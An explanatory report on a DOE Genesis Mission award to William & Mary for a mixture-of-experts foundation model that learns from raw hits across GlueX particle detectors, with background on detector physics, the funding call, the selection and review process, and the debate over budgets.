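# William &amp; Mary's Genesis Mission award for AI in particle physics

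## The award and what the team proposes to build

In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) selected a research project at William & Mary, a public university in Williamsburg, Virginia, for a Genesis Mission award. The Genesis Mission is the department's program to speed up science with artificial intelligence. Cristiano Fanelli, an associate professor of data science who works on AI for nuclear and particle physics, leads the project. The team wants to build one AI model that learns from the raw signals of several particle detectors at once. Physicists today mostly process those signals one detector at a time, with separate software for each task.

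The Department of Energy announced its selections on July 22. In its *GM RFA Awards List* (2026), the title of Fanelli's project begins with the tool, "Mixture-of-Experts Foundation Models", and then gives the purpose, "Scalable Holistic Reconstruction, Modeling, and Interpretation of Particle Interactions". William & Mary (2026) announced the award on July 27 and listed the national laboratories Jefferson Lab in Virginia, Brookhaven in New York and SLAC in California as partners, but named no researcher on the team other than Fanelli. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) includes the project among those that other institutions lead and Brookhaven contributes to, and also names only Fanelli.

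Selection allows the team to negotiate an award with the DOE, which reserved the right, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), to cancel negotiations and rescind a selection for any reason before it pays out money. Brookhaven still listed the project when it updated its page on October 8, which suggests that the selection had not been rescinded by then. Neither the DOE's list nor the university's announcement gives a sum, and in early December William & Mary's *In the News* page had no later item on the award. An undated Berkeley Lab page about other Genesis projects describes the lab's partner awards as still waiting for final funding agreements. The best guide to the size of Fanelli's award is the call for proposals, in which the DOE offered $500,000 to $750,000 for a nine-month Phase I project.

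Fanelli already held two federal grants in related areas. One was a National Science Foundation CAREER award of up to $500,000, which William & Mary said supported mapping the inside of protons and neutrons with deep learning. The other was $1 million from the DOE for AID2E, which the university said uses AI to help design detectors.

### How a collision becomes a list of particles

The team will test its model on GlueX, a Jefferson Lab experiment in which a beam of high-energy photons strikes protons. Some of the energy turns into new particles. Most of these decay too quickly for any instrument to detect, but the longer-lived ones, such as pions and kaons, fly outward through layers of detectors.

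Each detector consists of many small elements, such as wires, blocks of glass or light sensors. When a particle disturbs one of them, the electronics record which element responded, when, and often how strongly. This record is called a hit. Hits are the only evidence a collision leaves, and physicists collectively call them detector-level data.

Different detector systems measure different properties. Tracking detectors sit in a magnetic field and record points along a charged particle's path. The field bends the path, and the tightness of the bend gives the particle's momentum. Calorimeters stop particles and measure the energy they deposit, which also works for neutral particles that leave no track. Other detectors measure speed, either by timing a particle over a known distance or by detecting Cherenkov light, which a charged particle emits when it moves through a material faster than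 light does.

Reconstruction uses detector hits to work out which particles produced them. Software sorts the tracker's hits into groups that could lie on one path, fits a curve to each group and calculates a momentum from the curve. It gathers neighboring calorimeter hits into clusters and adds up their energy. It then extends the tracks outward, matches them with the clusters and with signals in the other detectors, and determines what kind of particle made each track, a step called particle identification.

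A DIRC, the type of detector on which Fanelli's group has done most of its work on foundation models, shows how much one system can depend on another. A charged particle crosses a bar of fused silica, a very pure glass, and emits Cherenkov light in a cone around its direction of flight. The opening angle θ of the cone depends on the particle's speed:

cos θ = 1 / (nβ)

Here β is the particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light in vacuum, and n is the refractive index of the silica, about 1.47. The light reflects along the inside of the bar, which preserves its angle, until it reaches an array of light sensors. *Application of a Mixture of Experts-based Foundation Model to the GlueX DIRC* (Fanelli, Giroux and colleagues, 2026) describes each detected photon as a hit with two position coordinates and an arrival time. One particle produces about 50 hits on average. These look like random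 scatter, and a clear pattern appears only when physicists combine the hits of many particles with the same momentum and direction.

The angle gives the particle's speed. To identify the particle, the software also needs its momentum, which comes from the tracker. Speed and momentum together determine the mass, and a kaon has about three and a half times the mass of a pion. The Cherenkov angles of the two particles differ by about 6 degrees at a momentum of 1 GeV/c, two-thirds of a degree at 3 GeV/c, and a sixth of a degree at 6 GeV/c. The standard method at GlueX traces the observed hits back through the known optics and compares how likely they would be for a pion and for a kaon. Fanelli and colleagues report that its performance degrades above roughly 3 GeV/c, where the angles converge.

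Physicists also need to run this chain in the other direction, predicting which hits a pion or a kaon should leave. To do this they simulate the detector, usually with Geant4, a program that follows particles through matter step by step. In a DIRC, the simulation has to follow every photon through every reflection, which takes a lot of computing time. Physicists are therefore interested in fast simulation, a learned or simplified substitute that produces similar hits in a fraction of the time.

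### Why each detector has its own software

Physicists have good practical reasons to process detector systems separately. A DIRC hit consists of a pixel and a time, while a calorimeter hit consists of a block and an energy. Each system has its own geometry, calibration and typical faults, and often its own group of specialists. Early processing also shrinks the data by reducing a track's many hits to a few numbers for momentum and direction, which any later program can use. If a result looks wrong, physicists can check each stage by itself.

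Those few numbers leave out some of what the detector recorded. Suppose a kaon decays into a muon and an unseen neutrino just after it leaves the tracker. The muon enters the DIRC with a different momentum and a slightly different direction. The identification software then compares the muon's light with the light expected from a particle with the kaon's momentum, and it may well identify the particle incorrectly. The detailed hits in several systems might contain signs of the decay, each too faint to be conclusive alone, but those signs can't be combined once every system has reduced its hits to a summary.

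Fanelli's main argument for the project, given in the university's announcement, is that the model should capture correlations between detector systems before software distills the data into "high-level reconstructed observables", meaning quantities such as a particle's momentum or energy. The argument is sound in principle, because a summary can't contain more information about a particle than the hits that went into it. How much this matters in practice is an open question. If the usual summaries already keep nearly everything relevant, starting from raw hits would add little. The model also has to learn from examples what physicists have built into the existing software by hand, such as the optics of the silica bars or the shape of a path in a magnetic field.

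The software is divided by task as well as by detector. Fanelli and colleagues point out that even within a single DIRC, researchers have tended to train separate neural networks to identify particles, simulate hits and remove noise, and that these networks share no structure. Each network has to be trained and maintained separately, and nothing it learns helps the others. The group's published models solve this problem, but each is still confined to one detector. The Genesis project is supposed to address the division between detectors too.

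### What a foundation model is

The proposed remedy uses foundation models, the technology behind chatbots. Fanelli (2026), in *Towards Foundation Models for Next-Generation Experiments at the EIC*, a talk to users of Brookhaven's accelerators, defines them as large pre-trained AI models that learn general representations from large datasets and that researchers can adapt to various tasks. A representation here is the set of numbers a network produces from its input. If those numbers capture what matters about a particle's hits, a small addition to the network can often use them to answer a specific question.

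Pre-training is the first and longest stage of learning. For a language model, it consists mostly of predicting the next word in a vast quantity of text, and nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answer. The same method works with hits. A network receives the first several hits of a track and predicts the next one, and to do this well it has to learn how hits depend on one another and on the particle's momentum. The network can then generate a whole track, one hit after another, so this form of pre-training also produces a fast simulation.

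Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task, usually with labeled examples. To get a particle identifier, researchers replace the part of the network that predicts hits with one that chooses between "pion" and "kaon", and train it on tracks of known type. They hope the network will need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, or be more accurate with the same number, because it starts with what it learned in pre-training. This has to be tested for each task. Fanelli and colleagues found no gain from pre-training for noise filtering in DIRC detectors.

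Models of this kind read and predict tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one. In a detector with pixels, each pixel can be a token. Time and energy vary continuously, so researchers have to divide them into bins first, and wide bins lose precision. Detector data also differ from text because they are sparse and spread out in space, as Park, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *FM4NPP*, a paper on a foundation model for nuclear and particle physics. The hits of a collision have no obvious order, unlike the words in a sentence, so a model's designers have to choose how to arrange them.

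Most of these models use a neural network design called the transformer. For each token in a sequence, it calculates how much weight to give every other token, then updates its description of that token with a weighted mixture of the rest. This suits hits well, because a single photon's position means little without the positions and arrival times of the others. It would also let a model connect a hit in the tracker directly with a hit in the calorimeter. However, the number of pairs a standard transformer must weigh grows with the square of the sequence length, so a collision with 1,000 hits across several detectors requires 400 times as many comparisons as a DIRC track with 50.

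A mixture of experts changes one part of the transformer. Normally every token passes through the same small sub-network after the weighing step. In a mixture of experts there are several such sub-networks, the experts, and a component called the router decides how much each contributes. Giroux and Fanelli (2025), in *Towards Foundation Models for Experimental Readout Systems Combining Discrete and Continuous Data*, write the output for an input x as

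z = Σ Rᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and Rᵢ(x) is the weight that the router gives it. In most designs the router sets all but a few of the weights to zero. A model can then have many experts, and so a large capacity, while each token uses only a small part of it. Training can push experts toward different specialties, or the designers can assign the specialties themselves. Giroux and Fanelli did the latter: pions went to one set of experts and kaons to another.

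### The proposal

The William & Mary team intends to combine these ingredients in a single model that takes in hits from several detector systems. The experts would specialize in different aspects of the detector data and together build a more complete picture of each particle interaction. Researchers would then fine-tune the model for simulation, noise filtering, particle identification, the reconstruction of whole collisions and the physics analysis that follows. The word "holistic" in the project's title refers to this joint use of detectors. Fanelli's talk uses almost the same phrase to describe what physicists could do after integrating data from several detector systems.

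The announcement does not specify what each expert will specialize in. In the group's earlier work, the DIRC models have experts for particle types, and the calorimeter model, which Fanelli summarizes in the talk, has experts for the materials in which particles deposit their energy. The new model could instead have an expert for each detector system. With the calorimeter model, the researchers could add an expert for a new material while freezing the rest of the network, and they needed relatively few new examples to train it. If something similar worked for whole detectors, a team could add a detector system to a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

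Unlike much of the earlier research, the project works from hits. Giroux and Fanelli noted in 2025 that foundation models in the field generally took in quantities that other software had already reconstructed, such as a particle's energy and momentum. Fanelli calls the planned system "one of the first" to learn at detector level across several systems. Other teams are pursuing similar work. Brookhaven's list includes a project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to extend FM4NPP to more types of data, and one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to apply the same model to other detectors and facilities. Iowa State University's *Professors Rosati and Dean Awarded DOE Genesis Mission Grant for AI Research* describes a foundation-model project, also led by MIT, that will use more than 300 petabytes of collision data.

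The team's firm commitments are fairly modest. It will develop a mixture-of-experts model that uses several detector systems and demonstrate the approach during Phase I with data from GlueX. William & Mary has not published which detector systems the demonstration must include or what level of performance would count as success. "Data from the GlueX experiment" could mean either simulated data or recorded collisions. The group's existing GlueX model was trained on simulated hits, for which the true identity of every particle is known. A demonstration on recorded data would be a harder and more convincing test, because physicists have to infer the particles' identities and the detector has faults that no simulation reproduces exactly.

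Most of the larger claims are hopes, and the university words them that way. The model could "potentially" perform better than existing methods and shorten the time researchers need to develop new applications. If Phase I succeeds, the team could adapt the model to the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), now under construction at Brookhaven, where electrons will collide with protons and heavier nuclei. The idea started with the EIC. *Foundation Models for Nuclear Physics*, an earlier invited talk by Fanelli, proposed a unified framework for that collider that would simulate the low-level response of each detector system and improve several reconstruction tasks. According to its abstract, the talk would also cover "key challenges that currently limit the feasibility of such models". William & Mary puts the data rates of the EIC's detectors at up to 100 terabits per second, which helps explain the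 appeal of fast, shared software there. For now, though, the model can learn from collisions only at GlueX, because the EIC has not produced any yet.

The group is starting from foundation models that each handle a single detector. *AI/ML for Imaging Cherenkov Reconstruction and Simulation* (Giroux, 2026) presented them to the EIC community on July 16, six days before the DOE's announcement. One is for the DIRC at GlueX, one for a DIRC planned for the EIC and one for calorimeters. The GlueX model works on the hits of one particle at a time and is given that particle's momentum and direction as three numbers. A model of whole collisions would have to handle far more hits, from many particles mixed together. Fanelli's talk introduces the step to several detectors with the words "more ambitiously" and lists it under "long-term perspective". The Phase I award gives the team nine months to start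 on it.

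## How the Genesis Mission chooses, funds and reviews projects

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the DOE's under secretary for science, directs it. The plan centers on a shared computing platform where researchers can use federal scientific data to train foundation models and build AI agents, programs that carry out research tasks with little supervision. The order provided no funding of its own, as Zhang reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025), an article for the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

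The DOE announced $320 million in first awards that December, most of it for national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois received $30 million for a consortium that builds AI models for science. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for other researchers. The DOE had opened some of these competitions in 2024, before the Genesis Mission existed, and Zhang describes the awards as a mix of new and previously planned work. The open competition that Fanelli's team entered began three months after the December announcement.

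### The call for proposals

On March 17, 2026, the DOE published *The Genesis Mission*, a call for proposals (DE-FOA-0003612) offering $293.76 million in awards. It covers 21 topics, from nuclear fusion to water supply, each divided into narrower focus areas. Small teams could apply for a nine-month Phase I award. Large teams that believed they had already met Phase I's goals could apply directly for a three-year Phase II award. The DOE later moved the Phase I deadline from April 28 to May 1.

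Every Phase I team had to choose one focus area. Neither William & Mary nor Brookhaven names the one Fanelli's team chose. The best match is 14-A, "Foundation Models of Particle Interactions and Cosmic Physics", which is very close to what William & Mary has announced. For 14-A, the DOE asks for models trained on data from nuclear and particle experiments, mentions the future Electron-Ion Collider as a possible source, and wants work that runs "from detector-level through to final scientific artifacts". Focus area 14-C, which covers AI methods for very large and complex physics datasets, would also have been a plausible choice.

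For this topic, the DOE hopes for an AI that learns from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys at the same time, and that can propose extensions to existing theory. A model of several detectors at GlueX would be a small part of that. The rules allow a Phase I team to work on only part of a focus area.

Teams needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories and the DOE's research facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. William & Mary and its three partner laboratories meet this condition. A Phase II team must include both a laboratory and a company. The university has not named a company among its partners, so Fanelli's team would probably have to recruit one before it could move to Phase II. The company would not have to receive DOE funding, but it would have to make a real intellectual contribution.

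### What counts as an AI advantage

Phase I teams must show that AI measurably improves a research workflow, which the DOE calls "AI advantage". The call's sections on purpose and review criteria give examples of the term but no strict definition. A team could show that its model makes better predictions, speeds up an experiment or links data more closely to hypothesis testing. It could also show that performance keeps improving as the team adds data or computing power. Teams may propose other measures, but the DOE wants a quantitative assessment of whether the approach is on course for a "transformative scientific capability" that would justify more funding.

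Each team proposes the measurements that the DOE will later use to decide whether to continue or stop its project. The DOE suggested that applicants use about half a page of their proposal for these "decision gate metrics". This may be the only practical way to run a competition that includes both fusion reactors and crop genetics. But letting teams propose their own metrics gives them a reason to choose targets they expect to reach, and it makes the AI advantage of different projects difficult to compare. The main safeguard was the merit review, in which the DOE told reviewers to ask how well the proposed research would achieve AI advantage.

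The DOE set more specific goals in some fields than in others. For the electricity grid, it wants decisions made 20 to 100 times faster and cost and reliability improved by at least 10 percent. For fundamental physics, it says only that AI could speed up analysis "by orders of magnitude". Before the July selections, IFP, a science and innovation policy think tank, argued that the DOE should concentrate on fewer challenges and define clear outcomes for each. It also advised the department to consider carefully what any new scientific model would add, because industry has led the development of such models. The possible benefits it listed included open models, training for scientists, and the use of knowledge that only the national laboratories have. A detector model could plausibly offer all of these.

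To measure progress, Fanelli's team could compare how often its model and GlueX's existing method confuse pions with kaons at a given momentum. It could also compare the model's simulation speed with Geant4's. To test scaling, it could train the model on a tenth, a third and all of the available data and check whether the errors keep falling. The most informative experiment would compare a model that uses several detector systems with an otherwise identical model that uses one, because the case for the project depends on that difference.

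### From 5,000 applications to 278 selections

The call drew the largest response to a funding opportunity in the DOE's history. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department received more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. On July 22 the DOE selected 278, a success rate of just under 5.6 percent. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the DOE.

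One of the 278 is a nuclear energy project that will receive $60 million over three years. All the others are Phase I awards, according to a report in *Science* that Agarwal quotes in *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE's First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*. Leaving out the large award barely changes the success rate, but Wright's total may include Phase II applications, in which case the Phase I rate was somewhat higher.

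The DOE also allowed each institution to lead only one application in each focus area, and each researcher to lead only one application in all. Some universities must have had to choose among their own scientists before applying, so the odds for a researcher with an idea were probably worse than the official odds.

Winning against this competition is good evidence that reviewers liked the proposal, but much weaker evidence that the model will work. Reviewers had five pages of technical description for each project, and the DOE announced its choices less than 12 weeks after the deadline. Scientific merit and impact counted most, followed by the technical approach, the team and its resources, and the budget. Applied energy projects also had to show commercial potential. The official who made the final selection could then consider other factors, including the department's priorities, the balance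 among its programs and, after an amendment in April, the availability of computing resources.

### What a Phase I team receives

Selection does not guarantee funding, because teams must still negotiate an agreement with the DOE. The DOE planned to keep these negotiations short by offering two standard agreements with fixed terms. It either pays only when a team completes an agreed milestone or reimburses the team's costs, much as it would with an ordinary grant. The department also reviews each applicant for financial and security risks, including undue influence by foreign governments, and requires a plan for managing and sharing data.

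The Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 has to cover the whole team, according to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). An equal split among William & Mary and the three laboratories would give each $125,000 to $187,500, enough to pay only a few people for nine months. The actual division is not public, and the rules allow partners to take part without funding.

Such a budget would not buy much computing time either, which matters for a project that has to train a large model. In March, the DOE said that national laboratories and companies might supply computing resources, but did not promise any. In July, it said that teams would gain access to the Genesis Mission's platform, including companies' AI models and software and the national laboratories' high-performance computers. It did not say how much computing time each team would get.

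In return, the DOE expects teams to put their data and models on the platform where practical, so that other authorized researchers can find and reuse them. It also accepted only research whose results can be published. Physicists outside the team should therefore eventually be able to judge the William & Mary model, although the DOE does not require publication by the end of Phase I.

### The review and the step to Phase II

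Six months into a project, the DOE holds a "go/no-go" review to decide whether the team is eligible for Phase II. A team can ask for up to three more months to finish an experiment or another planned task. Passing the review does not guarantee a Phase II award, and a project ends after Phase I if it does not receive one.

Phase II is much larger. The DOE describes it as three to five times the effort of Phase I per year, for three years. To get from there to a sum of money, the first step is to convert the nine-month award into a yearly rate:

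$500,000 × 12/9 ≈ $667,000 per year

$750,000 × 12/9 = $1,000,000 per year

The smallest Phase II award is then three times the lower rate for three years, and the largest is five times the higher rate for three years:

$667,000 × 3 × 3 ≈ $6 million

$1,000,000 × 5 × 3 = $15 million

DOE gives the same results in its answers to applicants, although its printed equations leave out the factors of three and five. The words "per year" make a big difference. The original call omitted them in most places, describing Phase II as three to five times the Phase I award, which would be $1.5 million to $3.75 million. DOE added the words in April and also allowed budgets above or below the range where appropriate.

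The DOE expects only "a small fraction" of Phase I teams to reach Phase II and has given no number. The fraction has to be small because giving all 277 Phase I teams from July even the smallest Phase II award would cost $554 million per year, nearly twice the value of the entire call.

For Phase II, the DOE also lets Phase I teams merge, drop members or bring in outside researchers. Fanelli's group could, for example, join one of the other groups building foundation models for particle detectors. That might improve its chances, but the combined team might not keep the William & Mary design. The DOE plans a second competition for both phases in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

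### An application before the results are in

This year's Phase I teams have until December 17, 2026, to apply for Phase II, but DOE won't review their projects until after that deadline. DOE says it will hold each review no earlier than six months after the award starts. When it wrote the call, it wanted projects to begin by July 1 and told applicants to budget through March 31, 2027. Even on that schedule, the six-month point would have fallen two weeks after the Phase II deadline. A project selected on July 22 can't reach that point before January 22, 2027, and any delay in the funding agreement would push it back further.

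The deadline nevertheless appears to stand. The call's entry on the federal grants website, also titled *The Genesis Mission* (2026), still listed December 17 as the closing date after the DOE updated one of the attached documents on July 20. The DOE says in the call that Phase I leaders can submit their Phase II proposals during the go/no-go reviews of fiscal year 2027, so it may intend to collect proposals in December and decide on them after reviewing each team's results. It can accept applications after the deadline but reserves the right to decline them without review.

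If the date holds, Fanelli's team must propose a three-year project after less than five months of work on the first one, with early results at best. The proposal would then have to rely heavily on the group's existing single-detector models, and it might have to promise a comparison between one detector and several that the team has not yet finished.

### The October awards

The DOE announced its next selections on October 8 in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's current name for AI.) The department made 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million in total and six more Phase I awards. The Phase II awards average about $13 million, close to the top of the expected range.

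The DOE announced these 12 Phase II awards less than three months after the July selections, before any Phase I project could have reached its review. They must therefore have gone to teams that applied for Phase II directly, so they can't be used to estimate how many Phase I teams will advance. Fundamental physics projects can win Phase II awards, since one went to a team led by MIT that will use AI to speed up lattice quantum chromodynamics, a method for calculating how quarks and gluons behave by placing them on a grid of points in space and time.

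The DOE counts 297 projects in the program's first year, but its announcements add up to 296, with 278 in July and 18 in October. The reason for the difference is unclear, and it is too small to affect anything else here.

The DOE published no total cost for the July awards, as ANS's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* pointed out. At $500,000 to $750,000 each, the 277 Phase I awards would cost $139 million to $208 million. Adding the $60 million nuclear project brings the total to between $199 million and $268 million. Gil gave a total of over $250 million at a summit that month, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). If his figure covers the same 278 projects, the average Phase I award is at least $686,000, and Fanelli's award is more likely to be near the top of the range than the bottom.

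Adding the October awards brings the total to between $361 million and $431 million, well above the $293.76 million in the call. This is probably because the call's money comes only from current and earlier budgets, while three-year awards also draw on future ones. If the DOE spread its 13 long awards evenly over three years, they would cost $73 million in the first year. All projects together would then cost $215 million to $285 million that year, which is less than the amount in the call. The remaining $146 million, due over the following two years, would have to come from the same future budgets that are supposed to pay for Phase I teams to continue.

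### The dispute over funding

The administration has advertised much larger sums than these. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts commitments from across the government. More than 15 agencies are contributing money, datasets and research facilities. Agarwal, writing for the Association of American Universities, found it unclear where the $5 billion would come from. AIP also reported that members of the mission's public-private consortium had pledged more than $800 million, some of which may be in kind. Google, for instance, pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Fanelli's award comes from the much smaller DOE call.

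Most of the DOE's own contribution is existing money. According to IFP, the $320 million of December 2025 and the $294 million in the call come mainly from the department's regular annual budget, which includes the Office of Science's spending of about $8 billion a year on basic research. Another part comes from the July 2025 budget law, which gave the DOE $150 million for AI in civilian science and $115 million for AI at its nuclear weapons agency.

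The DOE lists the Office of Science's Nuclear Physics program as a participant in focus area 14-A. Participation seems to mean contributing money, because in April the DOE removed two other offices from several focus areas on the grounds that they had "no associated funding" there. A Genesis Mission award for nuclear physics therefore probably uses funds that the program could have spent on other nuclear physics. The amount cannot be determined from the call, which gives a single total for all the offices.

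Public objections have been more about cuts elsewhere than about the Genesis Mission. At a House hearing in December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, welcomed the program but said the administration's cuts to the DOE would affect it. She cited a proposed 7 percent reduction for the Office of Science in fiscal 2026, billions of dollars in terminated grants and the dismissal of scientists.

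*Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar concern from Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden. He called the DOE's $300 million "a good thing to do" but worried that it came alongside a proposed 55 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. University groups often depend on both agencies, and Fanelli's CAREER award came from the foundation.

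Gil has replied that AI research is urgent and that Congress decides how much to spend. At the December hearing, he told the House committee that AI can speed up some scientific work by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and that it would be unacceptable for an adversary to make those gains first. In April 2026, he said that Congress had given the mission "fantastic support" but that the United States would need to do more to stay ahead of China. A National Science Foundation representative told Liu that the two agencies' programs complement each other.

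This argument supports spending on AI, but it doesn't settle whether that spending displaces other research. Gil is right that Congress makes the final decision, but the administration proposed the cuts that Ross and Ramzanali criticized, so it can't leave the whole question to Congress. The Genesis Mission will add to existing research if lawmakers raise the DOE's budget to pay for it, but some of that research will have to shrink if they leave the budget flat.

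For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum technology, which would support the Genesis Mission. When IFP wrote about the request, shortly before the July selections, the House had signaled that it would not provide the extra money, and the Senate was still deliberating. DOE has warned Phase I teams that eligibility for Phase II does not guarantee funds in their focus area, so Fanelli's team could meet all its own targets and still find no Phase II money for particle physics.

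## GlueX, the experiment that supplies the data

GlueX, short for "gluonic excitations", is an experiment in Hall D at Jefferson Lab. Its physicists search for particles that decay almost at once, so they have to measure all the charged particles and photons the decay produces, at low and high energies and in nearly every direction. No single detector can do that, which makes GlueX a reasonable place to test a model that combines data from several detectors. Fanelli knows the equipment well, having co-authored the collaboration's papers on the detector and its DIRC.

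### What GlueX looks for

Pions and kaons are mesons, particles that normally consist of a quark and an antiquark held together by gluons, the carriers of the strong force. According to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of that force, the gluon field inside a meson can also be excited and contribute to the meson's properties. Physicists call such a particle a hybrid meson. The main goal of GlueX is to search for hybrids, according to *Meson photoproduction at Jefferson Lab* (Mathieu, 2026).

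Some hybrids should have properties that no ordinary meson can have. Physicists label a meson by its spin J, its parity P (whether its wave function changes sign in a mirror image) and its charge conjugation C (whether the sign changes when particles and antiparticles trade places). For a quark and an antiquark with orbital angular momentum L and combined spin S, which is 0 or 1,

P = (−1)^(L+1) and C = (−1)^(L+S)

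A meson with J = 1, P = −1 and C = +1 must contain more than a quark and an antiquark. In a quark-antiquark pair, negative parity requires an even L, and positive C then requires S = 0. With no spin to add, J equals L, so it has to be even and can't be 1. Computer calculations predict this combination for the π₁, the lightest hybrid that comes in three charge states, as the pion does.

The evidence for the best candidate, the π₁(1600), has been inconsistent. *Search for π₁(1600) in a three-pion system at GlueX* (Belov and Afzal, 2026) recounts that two experiments reported it in decays to three pions in the 1990s. One of them, E852 at Brookhaven, reversed its finding after analyzing more data with a more complete model. The COMPASS experiment later found a signal in the same decay, but CLAS, a Jefferson Lab experiment that used photons, did not. GlueX has so far set upper limits on how often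 photons produce the particle. A hybrid would show up only in the masses and angles of its decay products, mixed with those of much more common mesons. Physicists therefore need very large samples of collisions in which they have identified every outgoing particle correctly.

### The beam, the target and the magnet

*The GlueX Beamline and Detector* (Adhikari, Akondi and colleagues, 2020) describes how the experiment works. Jefferson Lab's accelerator sends electrons with an energy of about 12 GeV through a diamond crystal about 50 micrometers thick. Some electrons slow down in the crystal and emit photons. Because the crystal's atoms are regularly arranged, many of these photons fall in a narrow energy range, which the operators set to between 8.4 and 9 GeV by tilting the crystal. Up to about 40 percent of the light is linearly polarized, which helps physicists work out how a collision produced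 a meson.

A magnet then bends the electrons onto a row of counters. The point where an electron lands shows how much energy it lost, which equals the energy of the photon it emitted. This method, called tagging, measures the photon's energy to about 0.1 percent. The photons travel 75 meters, pass through a 5-millimeter hole that removes the outer part of the beam, and enter a 30-centimeter cell of liquid hydrogen, whose nuclei are single protons.

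The cell lies inside a superconducting solenoid, a coil-shaped magnet that SLAC built in the early 1970s, with a field of about 2 tesla. Since the proton is at rest and the tagger gives the photon's energy, physicists know the total energy and momentum before each collision. They can check whether the particles they detect add up to the same totals.

### The detectors, from the target outward

A particle that leaves the target at a wide angle crosses the inner detectors and ends in the barrel calorimeter. One that flies forward leaves the magnet and passes through the DIRC and then the time-of-flight wall before reaching the forward calorimeter.

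| Detector system | What it consists of | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Start counter | 30 strips of plastic scintillator around the target | Time and energy loss of charged particles |
| Central drift chamber | 3,522 gas-filled tubes in 28 layers, each with a wire | Points on a track, and energy loss in the gas |
| Forward drift chamber | 24 flat wire chambers in four groups | Points on tracks within about 20° of the beam |
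| Barrel calorimeter | Lead sheets and scintillating fibers, inside the magnet | Energy, position and time of showers at 11° to 126° |
| DIRC | 48 bars of fused silica with two sensor arrays | Position and time of Cherenkov photons, for particles within 11° of the beam |
| Time-of-flight wall | Two crossed layers of scintillator strips, 5.5 meters from the target | Arrival time of charged particles |
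| Forward calorimeter | 2,800 blocks of lead glass | Energy, position and time of showers at 1° to 11° |

In a drift chamber, a charged particle knocks electrons out of the gas. The electrons drift to the nearest wire, and their travel time gives the distance between the track and the wire, to within about 0.13 millimeters in the central chamber. In a calorimeter, a photon sets off a shower of electrons, positrons and further photons, and the light from the shower gives the photon's energy. A scintillator emits a flash when a charged particle crosses it.

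GlueX's raw data are already somewhat processed. The calorimeter electronics, for example, sample each pulse every four nanoseconds but normally keep only a few numbers, such as its time, height and total size. A model trained on "raw" hits would learn from these numbers.

### One collision, followed through the detectors

Li (2026), in *Strangeness Production at GlueX*, studies a reaction that needs almost all of these systems:

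γ + p → K⁺ + π⁰ + Λ

The photon and proton turn into a kaon, a neutral pion and a Λ, a heavier relative of the proton. The neutral pion decays into two photons before it can reach any detector. The Λ typically travels a few centimeters and then often decays into a proton and a negative pion. To reconstruct the collision, physicists have to find three charged particles and two photons.

The tagger measures the energy of the incoming photon, and the start counter identifies the bunch of beam particles it came from, which sets the starting time. The drift chambers measure the momenta of the kaon, proton and pion. They also show that the proton and pion tracks meet away from the kaon's origin, as they should if a Λ decayed there. The calorimeters measure the two photons, whose combined mass should match that of a neutral pion. Energy loss in the central drift chamber can separate a proton from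 a pion up to about 1 GeV/c. Flight time can distinguish a forward-going kaon from a pion up to about 2 GeV/c, and at higher momenta physicists need the DIRC.

A kinematic fit then adjusts the measurements within their uncertainties until energy and momentum balance. Adhikari and colleagues found that the fit improved the mass resolution for another meson, the ω, from 26.1 to 16.4 MeV.

GlueX's software is thus less divided than the phrase "separate processing" suggests. The track fit already uses times from other detectors, and the software repeats the fit for each type of particle that might have left the track. But each system passes on only a few numbers, which could cause problems at several points in the analysis of this reaction.

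The kaon, for instance, may decay in flight and so cause the DIRC software to misidentify it. At 3 GeV/c a kaon travels about 22 meters on average before decaying, so roughly one in five decays before reaching the time-of-flight wall. The photons from the neutral pion can also land close to a charged particle in the forward calorimeter. When showers overlap there, the software divides the energy according to the shape of a typical shower. A model with access to the tracker's hits might divide it better, because it could use them to estimate where the charged particle entered.

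The kinematic fit catches some of these errors because energy and momentum no longer balance, and physicists then usually discard the collision. If a joint model works, one measurable benefit would be more usable K⁺π⁰Λ collisions from the same data, without an increase in false ones.

### Why pions and kaons become harder to separate

A particle with mass m and momentum p has a speed of β = p/√(p² + m²), as a fraction of the speed of light. The Cherenkov formula, cos θ = 1/(nβ), then becomes

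cos θ = √(1 + m²/p²) / n

With n = 1.47 for fused silica, a kaon (0.494 GeV/c²) at 3 GeV/c gives cos θ = 1.0134/1.47 = 0.6894, or an angle of 810.1 milliradians. A pion (0.140 GeV/c²) gives 1.0011/1.47 = 0.6810, or 821.7 milliradians.

| Momentum | Pion angle | Kaon angle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GeV/c | 821.7 mrad | 810.1 mrad | 11.6 mrad |
| 3.5 GeV/c | 821.9 mrad | 813.4 mrad | 8.5 mrad |
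| 6 GeV/c | 822.4 mrad | 819.5 mrad | 2.9 mrad |

At high momentum both particles travel at nearly the speed of light, so both angles approach the same limit. The difference is approximately

Δθ ≈ (m_K² − m_π²) / (2p² √(n² − 1))

and doubling the momentum therefore cuts it to a quarter.

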